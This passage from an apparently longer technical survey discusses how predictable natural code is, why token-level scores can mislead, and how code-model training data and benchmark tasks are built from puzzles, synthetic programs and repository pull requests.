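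Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu tried to separate the two in 2018. In one experiment they deleted the tokens most closely tied to syntax, such as keywords, operators and punctuation in code, and articles, conjunctions and punctuation in English. In another they kept the whole text and also gave the model the text's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. They used a plain n-gram model, an n-gram model with a cache that adds counts from nearby text, and an LSTM, which is a neural network that can use longer context. The table shows how much more predictable Java was than English, in bits per token.

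| Text given to the model | n-gram | n-gram with cache | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Syntax tokens deleted | 5.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Smaller sample, full text | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Smaller sample, with parse trees | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Deleting the syntax tokens widened the gap, which suggests that programmers also repeat themselves in their choice and order of names. But using parse trees removed roughly three quarters of the gap under the LSTM, the model that Casalnuovo and colleagues consider most reliable for this test. When the model is given the text's grammatical structure, Java is only about 1 bit per token more predictable than English, so grammar seems to explain much of the difference, but not all of it.

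The rest may come from choice: code is laborious to read and mistakes can have serious consequences, so programmers may prefer forms that their readers will recognise. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu looked for the same pattern in English that is hard to write or has to be precise. Under the LSTM, Java was about 4 bits per token more predictable than novels and plays, but only slightly more than 1 bit more predictable than United States law or cooking recipes. They acknowledge that this fits their explanation but does not prove it.

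### The objection about brackets and semicolons

The strongest criticism of the early figures came from *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019), which concluded that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more predictable than English. Rahman's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), gives detailed numbers from an earlier version of the work. In 24 million tokens of Java, separators such as brackets and semicolons made up 44% of the total, and separators, keywords and operators together made up 59%. Two of every five pairs of adjacent tokens ended in a separator, so a completion tool's top suggestion would often be a trivial bracket or semicolon.

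Removing these tokens roughly doubled the cross-entropy of Java for longer sequences. English had needed up to 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java, and now needed about 1.5 times as many. The ratio fell to about 1.2 when Rahman changed the English sample from books written over many centuries to Stack Overflow answers. Part of the original gap therefore came from comparing code with unusually varied English.

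This seems to contradict the wider gap that Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu found. In their 2019 paper, they attribute the disagreement to differences in how the two groups removed syntax tokens. The groups also used different texts, so we can't tell from the published numbers which comparison with English is fairer. The answer hardly matters for evaluating code models, because both groups found that the names and other content left after the removal are much harder to predict than the full text. A score averaged over all tokens will therefore be better than the score on the tokens that carry most of the content.

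When Rahman kept only tokens from Java's standard library, pairs of tokens were more predictable than in English, presumably because programmers open and close a file the same way in banking software as in hospital software. For public libraries, then, the results do not support the stronger form of the objection sometimes made, that sequences of calls are hard to predict. Calls to a project's own helpers are harder to predict, because a model trained on other code has no basis for predicting a name like `count_open_days` until it has seen that name in the repository.

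A name that appears once in code tends to appear again nearby. In the 2018 comparison, adding a cache lowered the cross-entropy of Java by more than 1 bit per token but had no effect on English. A code model given the surrounding files therefore has a large advantage on natural code, even if it does not understand what the names refer to.

### Breaking conventions without changing behaviour

If convention makes code predictable, code that breaks convention but behaves identically should be less predictable. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 by rewriting Java code without changing its meaning. For example, `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` do the same thing, but programmers nearly always write the first.

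The rewritten versions were mostly less predictable. Swapping the two sides of an addition or multiplication added about 0.75 bits per affected token under a plain n-gram model, and about 3 bits under one with a cache that captured patterns in the surrounding code. But removing unnecessary brackets made no significant difference under the plain model.

The same study shuffled variable names within methods. Shuffling names between variables of the same type added about 0.7 bits. In `longest_run`, this would be like swapping the names `best` and `current`, which both hold numbers. The function would still work, but it would end with `return current`. Swapping `best` with `previous`, which holds a character, would be stranger still. Allowing such shuffles between different types added about 1.7 bits.

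These experiments measure predictability, so they show that models rely on names and familiar forms, but not whether a model can still write correct code when these change. ReCode, a 2023 framework by Wang and colleagues, is closer to what an evaluator needs. As Kotti and colleagues summarise it, ReCode changes docstrings, variable names, syntax or formatting while preserving the meaning, and tests how well models perform after the changes. The models it covered, including CodeGen and InCoder, were particularly sensitive to changes in syntax. These models are several generations old, and current ones may handle such changes much better.

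More recently, *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared how certain two models were when writing the same seven numerical operations in different notations. For every operation, both were less certain in TVM IR, a format used inside a compiler, than in CUDA, the widely used language for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. So newer models also seem more confident in notations they know well, although lower confidence doesn't by itself mean the code is wrong.

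### Predictable code is more often correct

Unconventional code is also more likely to contain a mistake. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and compared the lines each fix deleted with their replacements. For fixes that deleted at most five lines, the replacements' cross-entropy was about 1.2 bits per token lower. When they included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the drop was only about 0.55 bits, perhaps because large fixes also change many lines that were never wrong.

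In one bug from Netty, a library for network programs, a programmer called `setSuccess` although the same file used `trySuccess` in three similar places. The faulty line had a cross-entropy of 5.96 bits per token, and the corrected line had 1.34. A model could have flagged the mistake from the local pattern alone, without information about what either method does.

Ray and colleagues also describe a bug in which a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line was easy to predict because it resembled existing code, and correcting it raised the line's cross-entropy by 5.75 bits. Predictability is evidence of correctness on average, but it is misleading when the conventional code is wrong.

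### What a good token score can hide

These findings support an argument against judging code models by how well they predict natural code:

1. Grammar, common idioms and the habits of a project make most tokens of natural code easy to predict.
2. A code model can learn these regularities from examples without working out what a particular function should compute.
3. Token accuracy, the share of tokens that a model guesses correctly, gives every token the same weight.
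4. A few tokens can decide whether a function does the right thing.

High token accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model can write a correct function. In the worked example, suppose the model's first guess is right for every token with a probability of at least 1/2 and wrong for the rest. It gets 7 of the 11 tokens (64%) right but misses `max`, `-`, `settings` and `GRACE_DAYS`, which together make the line subtract the grace period and never return a negative number.

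Token scores also make a model look better than it is because, after each guess, the researcher gives the model the programmer's real token, so a mistake can't affect the rest of the line. A model that writes code by itself has to continue from its own mistakes. If it closes the bracket after `days`, it produces `return max(0, days)`, which is short and conventional but charges borrowers for days when they owe nothing.

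The argument is weaker against perplexity than against token accuracy. Easy tokens add almost nothing to cross-entropy, so once two models have both learned the grammar, their perplexities differ mainly because of the hard tokens. Some tokens are hard because the model has to work out what the code should do, and others, such as `GRACE_DAYS`, because somebody chose an arbitrary name. Perplexity counts both kinds, but only the first has much to do with solving a puzzle.

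### The same models on both measures

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) tested the same models in both ways in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, which makes it possible to check the argument. They measured perplexity on 100 random GitHub files in each of 12 languages, and functional correctness on HumanEval. The table lists the models that have both results, with perplexity measured on the Python files.

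| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on GitHub Python | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 billion | 1.47 | 28.8% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2.68 | 11.6% |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 2.95 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 3.00 | 6.4% |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 3.18 | 5.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two measures correlate well and that perplexity is a useful estimate of performance on other tasks that takes little compute. The two best models on one measure are also the two best on the other. But CodeParrot predicted GitHub code slightly better than GPT-Neo and PolyCoder, yet solved the fewest puzzles. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, is 0.7 across all five models and 0.4 without Codex.

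Leaving Codex out makes sense because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, which may have included the files used to measure its perplexity. But with four or five models, neither correlation means much. The gap in perplexity between CodeParrot and GPT-Neo is also only about 0.02 bits per token.

Another possible explanation for CodeParrot's low score on the puzzles is that it trained only on Python code. GPT-Neo's training data also included a large amount of ordinary text, which may have helped it with the English descriptions in HumanEval. However, PolyCoder also trained only on code and still solved more puzzles than CodeParrot.

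The results fit a moderate version of the argument. Perplexity distinguished a strong model from a weak one in 2022 but couldn't reliably order models that were close together. Later evidence also suggests some connection between confidence and correctness. In a 2025 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kotti and colleagues, code that models wrote with more uncertainty was less likely to work. Such a connection is useful for deciding which code to review first, but it cannot replace running the code.

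### Following conventions is part of the job

The main reply to the argument is that conventions are part of real programming, because other people have to read and maintain code, and familiar forms make that easier. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues asked 60 people with programming experience to compare pairs of equivalent Java lines, and they preferred the more predictable line 62% of the time. The preference is modest, since guessing would give 50%, but it exists even for trivial differences. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu also cite research showing that open-source projects more readily accept contributions that match their style.

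Conventions can also affect whether code is correct, as in the Netty bug. A model that doesn't follow the lending project's convention of counting days with `count_open_days` gets the wrong answer, so the project's conventions contain part of the specification.

Benchmark puzzles hardly test this skill, because their tests don't check style and there is no surrounding project whose conventions the model could follow. A high puzzle score therefore doesn't show whether a model would notice and use `count_open_days`.

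The opposite problem, where a model follows a familiar pattern when it shouldn't, also occurs on puzzles. All six models in Sharifloo and colleagues' study did this on the HumanEval problem about nested brackets, and running the tests exposed the error. Natural code needs tests too, because a prediction score can rise when a model follows conventions but can't show when following them produces the wrong behaviour.

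### Copied code

Some natural code is predictable because it is a copy. Programmers copy files from one repository to another, and a project may include the complete source code of a library. When Xu and colleagues collected training data for PolyCoder, they removed files with identical contents. This cut the number of files by nearly 30% and the data from 424 to 254 gigabytes. In Kotti and colleagues' sample, removing exact copies cut the number of files by a similar share, from 430,359 to 296,543.

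The two figures are not equally important. Most of the copies Kotti and colleagues found seem to have been nearly empty files, which would barely affect an average over tokens. Xu and colleagues had already discarded files with fewer than 100 tokens, so their copies contained real code.

Duplicate files inflate a model's score when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set. Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of the tokens in new files and 95% in files it has seen, and 30% of the test tokens are in files it has seen. Its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5%, which is 10.5 points higher than its accuracy on new files. This is a form of contamination, like the memorised solutions that can inflate scores on puzzles.

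Removing identical files misses files that differ by one character and new files that contain a copied function. But removing every repeated line would also remove ordinary habits, such as the standard way of writing a loop. As a compromise, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues removed duplicate files in their 2019 study, and from the test data they also removed code that looked automatically generated and any line that appeared more than 100 times. They kept less frequent repetition because programmers often write the same line independently.

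### Code that models helped to write

The definition of natural code as code that people wrote is harder to apply now that models write code too. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) state in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that models already write or help write a growing share of the code in open-source repositories. The exact share is hard to measure because code carries no reliable mark of who wrote it. Mao and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper discusses, had to infer authorship by combining simple rules with a language model.

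The change would matter less if models wrote code just as people do. Improta and colleagues took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, gave three models the docstring and signature of each, and compared the results.

| Language | Average lines, people | Average lines, models | Average cyclomatic complexity, people | Average cyclomatic complexity, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
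| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The models also used 12 to 15% fewer distinct tokens, and their code was more predictable than human code once the researchers replaced names with placeholders. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much human-written code differs from the AI-written code that ends up in repositories. The models saw only a docstring and a signature, so they could not have known about requirements like the lending project's grace period. They were also older or smaller, including GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java. A current coding agent can read the rest of the project before writing code, and a programmer may edit the result before accepting it.

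A repository with a lot of AI-written code tests a model differently from one written by people. If models share habits, a new model may predict AI-written code easily because it resembles the model's own output, and its score will be a weaker measure of how well it handles human conventions. Choosing older repositories, as Sagenschneider did, avoids this problem, but older public code is more likely to be in a model's training data. New repositories, such as those created after December 2024 in RealBench, reduce that risk but are more likely to contain AI-written code.

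## The trade-off between corpus size and program simplicity

Researchers who train or compare code models want a corpus that is both large and simple enough to learn from, which is hard to get. Programming puzzles need no outside code, but they can be hard to solve, and they are scarce because somebody has to write each one. Open-source projects contain millions of methods, most of them easy, but few make sense without the rest of their project.

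### Wright's change of corpus

In his Imperial College London master's thesis, *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings*, Wright (2019) explains why he chose natural code over puzzles. He wanted to know whether a neural network represents a program better if it also receives the program's control-flow graph, a diagram of possible steps that researchers can use to compute cyclomatic complexity.

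In *NAPS* (2018), Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin presented a collection of Java contest solutions from Codeforces, which they converted into a small language of their own. The solutions average 21.7 lines.

| Part of NAPS | Programs | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 16,410 | Links to the contest problems, and 300 machine-generated descriptions per program |
| Training | 2,231, including 1,649 fragments of solutions | Written by people from the contest community |
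| Test | 485 | Written by people from the contest community |

The following is a Python version of one NAPS program.

```python
def main(var0, var1):
    var2 = min(var0, var1)
    var3 = (var0 + var1) // 3
    return min(var2, var3)
```

It gives the largest number of three-person teams that two groups can form if every team needs someone from each group. The code is easy to read, but the formula takes some thought to find, and the program contains no clue to its purpose. The descriptions in NAPS mostly spell out the steps, so a model doesn't have to find the algorithm. Even so, the best model Zavershynskyi and colleagues tried solved only 8.8% of the test problems, although it could check 64 candidate programs against some examples before choosing one.

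Wright's argument for leaving NAPS has five premises:

1. Neural networks need many examples, and NAPS is small by the standards of deep learning. The models that did well on it tended to overfit, which means that they learned quirks of the training programs that do not carry over to new ones.
2. NAPS programs are short but intricate. Every model found them hard to represent, so differences between models were hard to see.
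3. The aim was to compare equivalent models, not to build the best possible one, so an easier corpus would do.
4. Open-source projects offer far more code, and their methods are generally simpler than contest solutions.
5. Natural code comes in large classes whose parts depend on each other, but a researcher can cut out single methods and treat each as one example.

He therefore switched to methods from large, popular Java projects such as Elasticsearch and the Spring Framework. He also considered natural code closer to the practical goals of program synthesis.

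Wright asserts that the Java methods are simpler but doesn't measure this. Later counts of Java methods support him on length and branching, since most are shorter than the average NAPS solution and branch little. It is still only a reasonable guess that their algorithms are also easier.

The premise about size did not matter for Wright's experiment. He trained his networks on 13,000 methods, fewer than the 16,410 unlabelled programs in NAPS, all of which he could have used because his task needed no problem descriptions. The switch gave him simpler programs but not more of them.

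### The experiment and its result

Wright trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. His version compressed each token into four numbers. If the rebuilt method matches the original, the compressed form has kept the information.

First he removed most names. Nearly all variables became `id`, and calls to other methods became `other_method`, which reduced the vocabulary to 143 tokens. The last line of `days_overdue` would become roughly this:

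```text
return other_method(0, id - id.id)
```

This removes the two tokens hardest to predict, `settings` and `GRACE_DAYS`. It also hides whether a call goes to a public library or a helper in the same project. Wright's corpus came from natural code, but the input to his networks left out the dependencies that most distinguish natural code from puzzles.

He then compared three versions of the network, which differed only in the links they received between tokens.

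| Links between tokens | Tokens rebuilt correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| From each token to the next | 83.5% |
| Along the possible control flow | 83.0% |

Wright had expected the opposite order. He explains that the version without links did best because this kind of network blends each token with the tokens linked to it and cannot distinguish them afterwards. Without links, the network only has to learn a separate code for each of the 143 tokens. That is easy, but Wright acknowledges that the result contains no information about the program as a whole. The other two versions often guessed common tokens such as `id` and closing brackets.

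Low branching explains why the two versions with links nearly tied. Most of the methods ran straight through from top to bottom, so their control-flow graphs were almost the same as a chain from each token to the next. The two networks therefore received nearly the same input.

A corpus that rarely contains the property under test dilutes the average effect of that property. If control-flow information improved accuracy by 2 points on methods that branch, and 30% of methods branch, the average gain would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. A gain that small is easy to miss when accuracy has a standard deviation of about 15 points, as it did here. A larger sample of the same code would reduce the noise but leave the average gain at 0.6 points. Scoring the branching methods separately or including more of them would help more.

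Contest solutions usually branch much more, so they would probably have tested the idea better. Wright chose the easier corpus to make differences between models visible, but the lack of branching that made it easy may have hidden the difference he was looking for. But NAPS would not have solved the blending problem, and he trained only very small networks, so the experiment provides little evidence about control-flow graphs in general. He calls for replication.

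### Randomly generated programs

A third option is to generate programs at random, which gives a corpus of any size and any level of simplicity. As Clymo, Manukian and colleagues explain in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (2019), researchers turned to this method because they often worked with small, special-purpose languages in which people had written little code. They usually draw a random program that the language's grammar allows, run it on random inputs and record the outputs. They then train a model to work out the program from the inputs and outputs.

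Researchers often generated their test problems in the same way as their training problems, so a high score could mean only that the model had learned the generator's patterns. Clymo and colleagues cite an earlier system for editing text that reached 97% on synthetic problems but only 38% on real ones.

In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019), Shin, Kant and colleagues used Karel to study the problem. Karel is a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid of walls and markers. The model receives five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program runs, and has to write the program. Its answer counts as correct if it also works on a sixth pair. They trained an existing model on its usual synthetic data and then changed the test problems.

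| Test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The usual synthetic test set | 73.52% |
| The same programs with more varied grids | 27.9% |
| The same programs with large piles of markers in 85% of cells | 0.04% |
| Programs with one `while` loop inside another | 0.64% |
| Programs consisting of a single action | 16% |
| 36 exercises that people had written for students | 11.1% |

The result for single actions is the most surprising, because these are the simplest possible programs. The model had scored 99.24% on the programs without loops or conditions in the usual test set. But every program in its training data contained at least two actions, including at least one that moved the robot. The model had evidently learned these accidental limits along with the language.

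Shin and colleagues then retrained the model on the same programs with a more even mix of grids. Accuracy on the unusual grids, which had been below 5% in several cases, rose to between 57% and 80%. Results on the student exercises improved less, from 4 correct answers out of 36 to 7. Most of these exercises come with one example, not five. When the researchers also varied the number of examples during training, the model solved 11, and it solved 12 when they did this with the original mix of grids. Matching how people specify problems therefore helped more on the student exercises than evening out the grids.

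Random generation therefore has the same weakness as Wright's corpus. The Java methods in that corpus rarely branched because of how programmers write Java, and the Karel programs never consisted of a single action because of how researchers generated them. More examples from the same source would not have filled either gap.

### Codex-S: simple functions from large projects

To get both size and simplicity, OpenAI's Codex team searched a large body of code for its simple parts. Codex's training files contained classes, scripts and configuration as well as standalone functions. The team suspected that this mismatch with HumanEval's standalone problems lowered Codex's score, so they collected standalone problems and trained Codex further on them to produce Codex-S.

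The researchers collected about 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation websites. These sites usually keep their tests secret, so the researchers made tests from the examples in the problem statements or submitted wrong solutions to find out which cases those solutions failed.

About 40,000 more problems came from open-source projects. The team ran each project's integration tests, which check that its parts work together, and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function they called. If a function received `"aabbbc"` and returned 3, that record could serve as a unit test.

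The projects contained millions of candidate functions, but the selection process removed most of them. Some take no input or return no output. Others use objects that the team couldn't save and restore outside the project. `longest_run` would pass this selection, while `days_overdue` would probably fail because it needs a `Loan` object. The remaining functions were mostly building blocks of command-line tools, and the team notes that writing them takes no advanced algorithms. The method found natural code that is easy to write and can run outside its project, but it left out most of the code that can't.

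The team had Codex write 100 programs for each problem. If none passed the tests, they dropped the problem as either ambiguous or too difficult. They also repeated the check to remove problems whose results changed from run to run.

Across model sizes, Codex-S beat Codex by an average of 6.5 percentage points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. The team did not report how much of the gain came from the contest problems and how much from the project functions.

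### phi-1: filtering for educational value

Two years later, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, took a similar approach to the first stage of training. From reading random samples of a standard collection of repository code, they listed four faults:

- Many samples depend on other files, so they are hard to understand alone.
- Typical samples do no meaningful computation and only define constants, set parameters or configure a user interface.
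- Code with a real algorithm is often buried in complex or badly documented functions.
- Some topics and uses are much more common than others.

The second fault is close to what Wright counted as an advantage. He wanted methods that every model could represent, so it helped that most of them did little. But Gunasekar and colleagues wanted a model to learn algorithms, and code that does little contains few of them.

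"Textbooks Are All You Need" describes a filter that reduced 35 billion tokens of Python code and Stack Overflow posts to about 6 billion. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding, and a small classifier learned to predict these ratings for the rest. One highly rated sample contains short functions that calculate distances between vectors, while a low-rated one sets the starting values of an editor plug-in.

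A model with 350 million parameters solved 20 HumanEval problems (12.19%) when trained on the unfiltered data, and 29 (17.68%) when trained on the filtered data for fewer than half as many steps. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 to the filtered data brought the total to 33.

The full phi-1 model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained further on about 880,000 short exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. It scored 50.6%, up from 29% before the exercises. These are synthetic programs too, but a language model wrote them instead of a random generator. A model that receives the same request many times tends to return minor variations on the same exercise, so Gunasekar and colleagues prescribed different function names for the exercises and different topics and readers for the textbooks.

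### Did the models learn to program or to take the test?

Both teams made their training data more like HumanEval, then measured their gains on it. Their higher scores could mean that simple programs are better training data in general, or only that the models had more practice with this type of question.

The phi-1 results offer a way to examine the second explanation. Gunasekar and colleagues split the HumanEval problems into those that closely resembled any of the exercises and those that did not, then compared phi-1 on both groups with StarCoder, a model about 12 times its size.

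| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a close match | 26.9% | 29.0% |

All of phi-1's lead comes from problems that resemble its exercises. This probably reflects skill at a certain kind of problem more than memorisation. After the team deleted the 42,500 closest exercises and retrained the model, it still scored 50.6% overall. With 354,000 exercises deleted, it scored 45.1%, compared with StarCoder's 41.5%.

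*Textbooks Are All You Need* also tests phi-1 on 50 deliberately unusual problems, written by colleagues who had not seen the model's training exercises. GPT-4 graded the answers. The paper presents the results as a clear win for phi-1, but phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. On HumanEval, phi-1 scored 51% and StarCoder 34%.

There is some evidence that phi-1 learned more than the exercises covered. After training on them, it wrote better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two Python libraries that the exercises did not use. But the team shows only a few examples of this, and acknowledges that phi-1 lacks the knowledge of specific interfaces and less common packages that larger models have. None of these tests includes code from a project, so they can't show whether training on simple programs helps or harms a model that has to find and use a helper like `count_open_days`.

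Strict filtering also leads to more repetition as training runs grow. phi-1's first stage made about eight passes over its data. The Laguna models each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, and a corpus of 6 billion tokens would repeat 5,000 times in a run that long. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, in which strict filtering for Laguna M.1 made the best parts of the data repeat too often. For the next model, the developers removed only web data that was almost certainly noise and used quality scores to decide how often to sample the rest. This evidence is about web text more than code, but it suggests that the benefit of phi-1's filter may not extend to much larger models.

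### Turning repositories into training tasks

Coding agents have changed what a training corpus has to contain. Developers now train them largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding an agent when its solution to a task passes the tests. The agent also needs a project it can search and run. This removes one reason for cutting functions out of their projects, but somebody has to get each project working first.

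Tasks are usually built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can discuss and accept. Many pull requests resolve an issue, which is a written bug report or request. A task can use the issue as its description, the project before the change as its starting point, and the tests from the pull request to check the solution.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, report how many pull requests survive each step of such a pipeline.

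| Step | Pull requests left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All collected pull requests | 29,511,758 | |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 29.1% |
| Also have a linked issue | 805,598 | 9.4% |
| Come from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72.5% |
| Run successfully, with a test that fails before the change and passes after it | 41,349 | 7.1% |
| Have a clear issue, according to three language models | 33,049 | 79.9% |
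| Give the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% |

Multiplying the shares gives the yield of the whole pipeline:

$$
0.291 \times 0.094 \times 0.725 \times 0.071 \times 0.799 \times 0.971 \approx 0.0011
$$

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. The largest single loss comes from getting the projects to run. An agent has one attempt to work out how to install each repository and run its tests, and it succeeds with only about 20% of them. Typical obstacles are missing system software, incompatible versions and private packages that require a password.

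This loss partly reflects a choice about how much money and computing time to spend. In a trial on 103 tasks, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the best agent's success rate from 27.1% to 62.7%. Badertdinov and colleagues estimate the model fees for the full run at $1,900, or about 6 cents per finished task. Building and checking the environments also took 26,400 hours of computing, or about 50 minutes per finished task.

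Earlier pipelines lost many candidates at the same point. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports that 123,179 of 146,568 candidate tasks failed to install, leaving 23,389. The first *SWE-rebench* (2025) began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, narrowed them to 153,400 candidates, and ended with just over 21,000 working tasks. Specialised fields start with a smaller supply. *OriGent* (2026), which covers hardware design, began with 257,099 pull requests and had 25,003 left before it tried to build any environments.

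Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba report a much higher yield in *SWE-Universe* (2026). They narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about a million candidates and built working environments for 75.9% of them. This produced 717,122 tasks, or one for every 46 of the original pull requests. Another 90,571 tasks from pull requests without a linked issue brought the total to 807,693.

If SWE-rebench V2 had also had a 75.9% success rate at the running step, and its later checks had still removed the same shares of candidates, it would have ended with about 344,000 tasks instead of 32,079. The comparison is rough because the two pipelines accept different things. The Alibaba agent can revise its work for up to 100 turns on each pull request and may write a new test if the existing ones are hard to run. SWE-rebench V2 works out one installation per repository and reuses it for all of that repository's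 tasks.

### How far the trade-off still applies

NAPS had 2,231 programs with human-written descriptions, and far more usable tasks are available now. The newer programs also keep their dependencies. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes only 34 lines in 3 files, but the agent has to find where to make those changes in a whole project.

Developers still select for simplicity. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed pull requests that changed too many files or lines, partly to avoid overly complex tasks. SWE-rebench V2 leaves out systems that need several services or an external database, because each project must fit into one container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining tasks from repositories with synthetic ones, then filtering them for quality and difficulty and balancing the programming languages.

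Training on such tasks improves models' work inside repositories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt their tasks, kept 500,000 successful attempts and trained another model on them. Its score rose from 50.3% to more than 61% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and from about 31% to more than 46% on a version with several programming languages. This goes beyond the Codex-S and phi-1 results, because the test tasks come from real projects. But the training and test tasks again share a format, an issue and the tests from a pull request, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format.

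A large set of tasks is also less useful if the tests are unreliable. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of 2,438 tasks. Two language models looked for requirements in the tests that an agent couldn't know, such as the name of a private helper that the issue never mentions. A suspected fault counted only if the models could write a reasonable alternative fix, run it, and see it fail the test. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests the models judged, 55% had such a fault. After repairs and removals, 1,087 tasks remained, less than half of the original.

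To test whether the audit was worth the loss, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

They also tested a rule that took less work, dropping the tasks that the model never solves, much as OpenAI had done for Codex-S. It brought no gain on average across the two benchmarks. In their sample, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a faulty test, so the rule removes many bad tasks. But a task on which every attempt fails has almost no effect on this kind of training, because the model learns by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts. Faulty tests do harm in the tasks that the model sometimes solves, where they reward some correct fixes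 and reject others. The rule keeps these tasks, and 20% of them had a faulty test.

When the researchers added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong solutions that had previously passed, the benchmark scores did not change detectably. Because their main comparison used sets of equal size, it shows that a reliable task is more useful than an unchecked one, but not whether 1,087 audited tasks would beat the much larger collections that the newest pipelines produce.

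## Turning natural code into a task with a checkable answer

Faulty tests like those in SWE-Gym are common because nobody wrote the original code to be a benchmark task. A puzzle's author writes the description, solution and tests together, for a reader who has no other information. In a real project, people write them at different times, for colleagues who already know the program. Anyone who turns natural code into a benchmark task has to add the information an outsider would lack, and can easily add too little or too much.

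### From a method to a task

A researcher can make a task from a past change, like the training tasks built from pull requests, or from a single function. For a function, the researcher deletes the body and asks the model to write it again.

Suppose that the lending project once had no `count_open_days` helper, that its library closes only on Sundays, and that `days_overdue` used to count every day:

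```python
def days_overdue(self, today):
    days = (today - self.due_date).days
    return max(0, days - settings.GRACE_DAYS)
```

A librarian opens an issue that reads "We charge people for Sundays, when we're closed." A programmer then submits a pull request that adds `count_open_days`, uses it in `days_overdue`, and includes a test.

To turn a pull request into a task, the researcher first has to get the old project running by restoring the files to their state just before the pull request and installing the versions of Python and the packages that the project used at the time. Even a finished benchmark may not run everywhere. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation uses only the 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

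The task also needs a request. The researcher can use the issue or, for a single function, the docstring, but either may leave out something important. A language model could write a fuller description from the finished code, but Li, Gao and Zhang (2025) found in *MRG-Bench* that such descriptions differ in meaning from developers' comments. For their benchmark of repository functions, they kept the developers' comments and dropped only those with almost no information, such as "return String".

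The next decision is how much of the project to show the model. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) used projects that averaged 438,000 lines, far more than a model could read at once. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose files that shared words with the issue. It resolved 4.8% when given the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when the researchers also hid the code far from the changed lines. The model and the tests were the same each time, so the score tripled only because the researchers had done more of the searching. The choice is less arbitrary for a coding agent, which can do its own searching.

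Finally, the researcher needs tests, either from the pull request or from elsewhere in the project. Li, Gao and Zhang started with 1,000 repositories and kept 152 that ran on Linux and passed most of their own tests. Only 23 of these had functions with a developer's comment, a dependency and a test. The team then removed functions with uninformative comments and those whose tests did not run every line, which left 383 functions from 22 projects.

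### A correct answer that fails and a wrong answer that passes

Suppose the programmer's pull request contained this test:

```python
from lending.opening_hours import count_open_days

def test_sundays_do_not_count():
    assert count_open_days(date(2026, 3, 7), date(2026, 3, 9)) == 1
```

Between Saturday 7 March and Monday 9 March, only the Monday counts. The test is useful to the programmer's colleagues, but the issue never mentions a function called `count_open_days`. A model might reasonably do the whole calculation in the method:

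```python
def days_overdue(self, today):
    elapsed = (today - self.due_date).days
    days = [self.due_date + timedelta(days=n) for n in range(1, elapsed + 1)]
    open_days = sum(day.weekday() != 6 for day in days)
    return max(0, open_days - settings.GRACE_DAYS)
```

This version charges every borrower correctly, but the test fails on its first line because there is no `count_open_days` to import. A test is too narrow if it accepts only one implementation when the request allows several.

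The researcher could replace it with a test of what the librarian cares about. Here `loan_due` creates a loan with a given due date, and the grace period is three days.

```python
def test_closed_days_are_free():
    loan = loan_due(date(2026, 3, 2))
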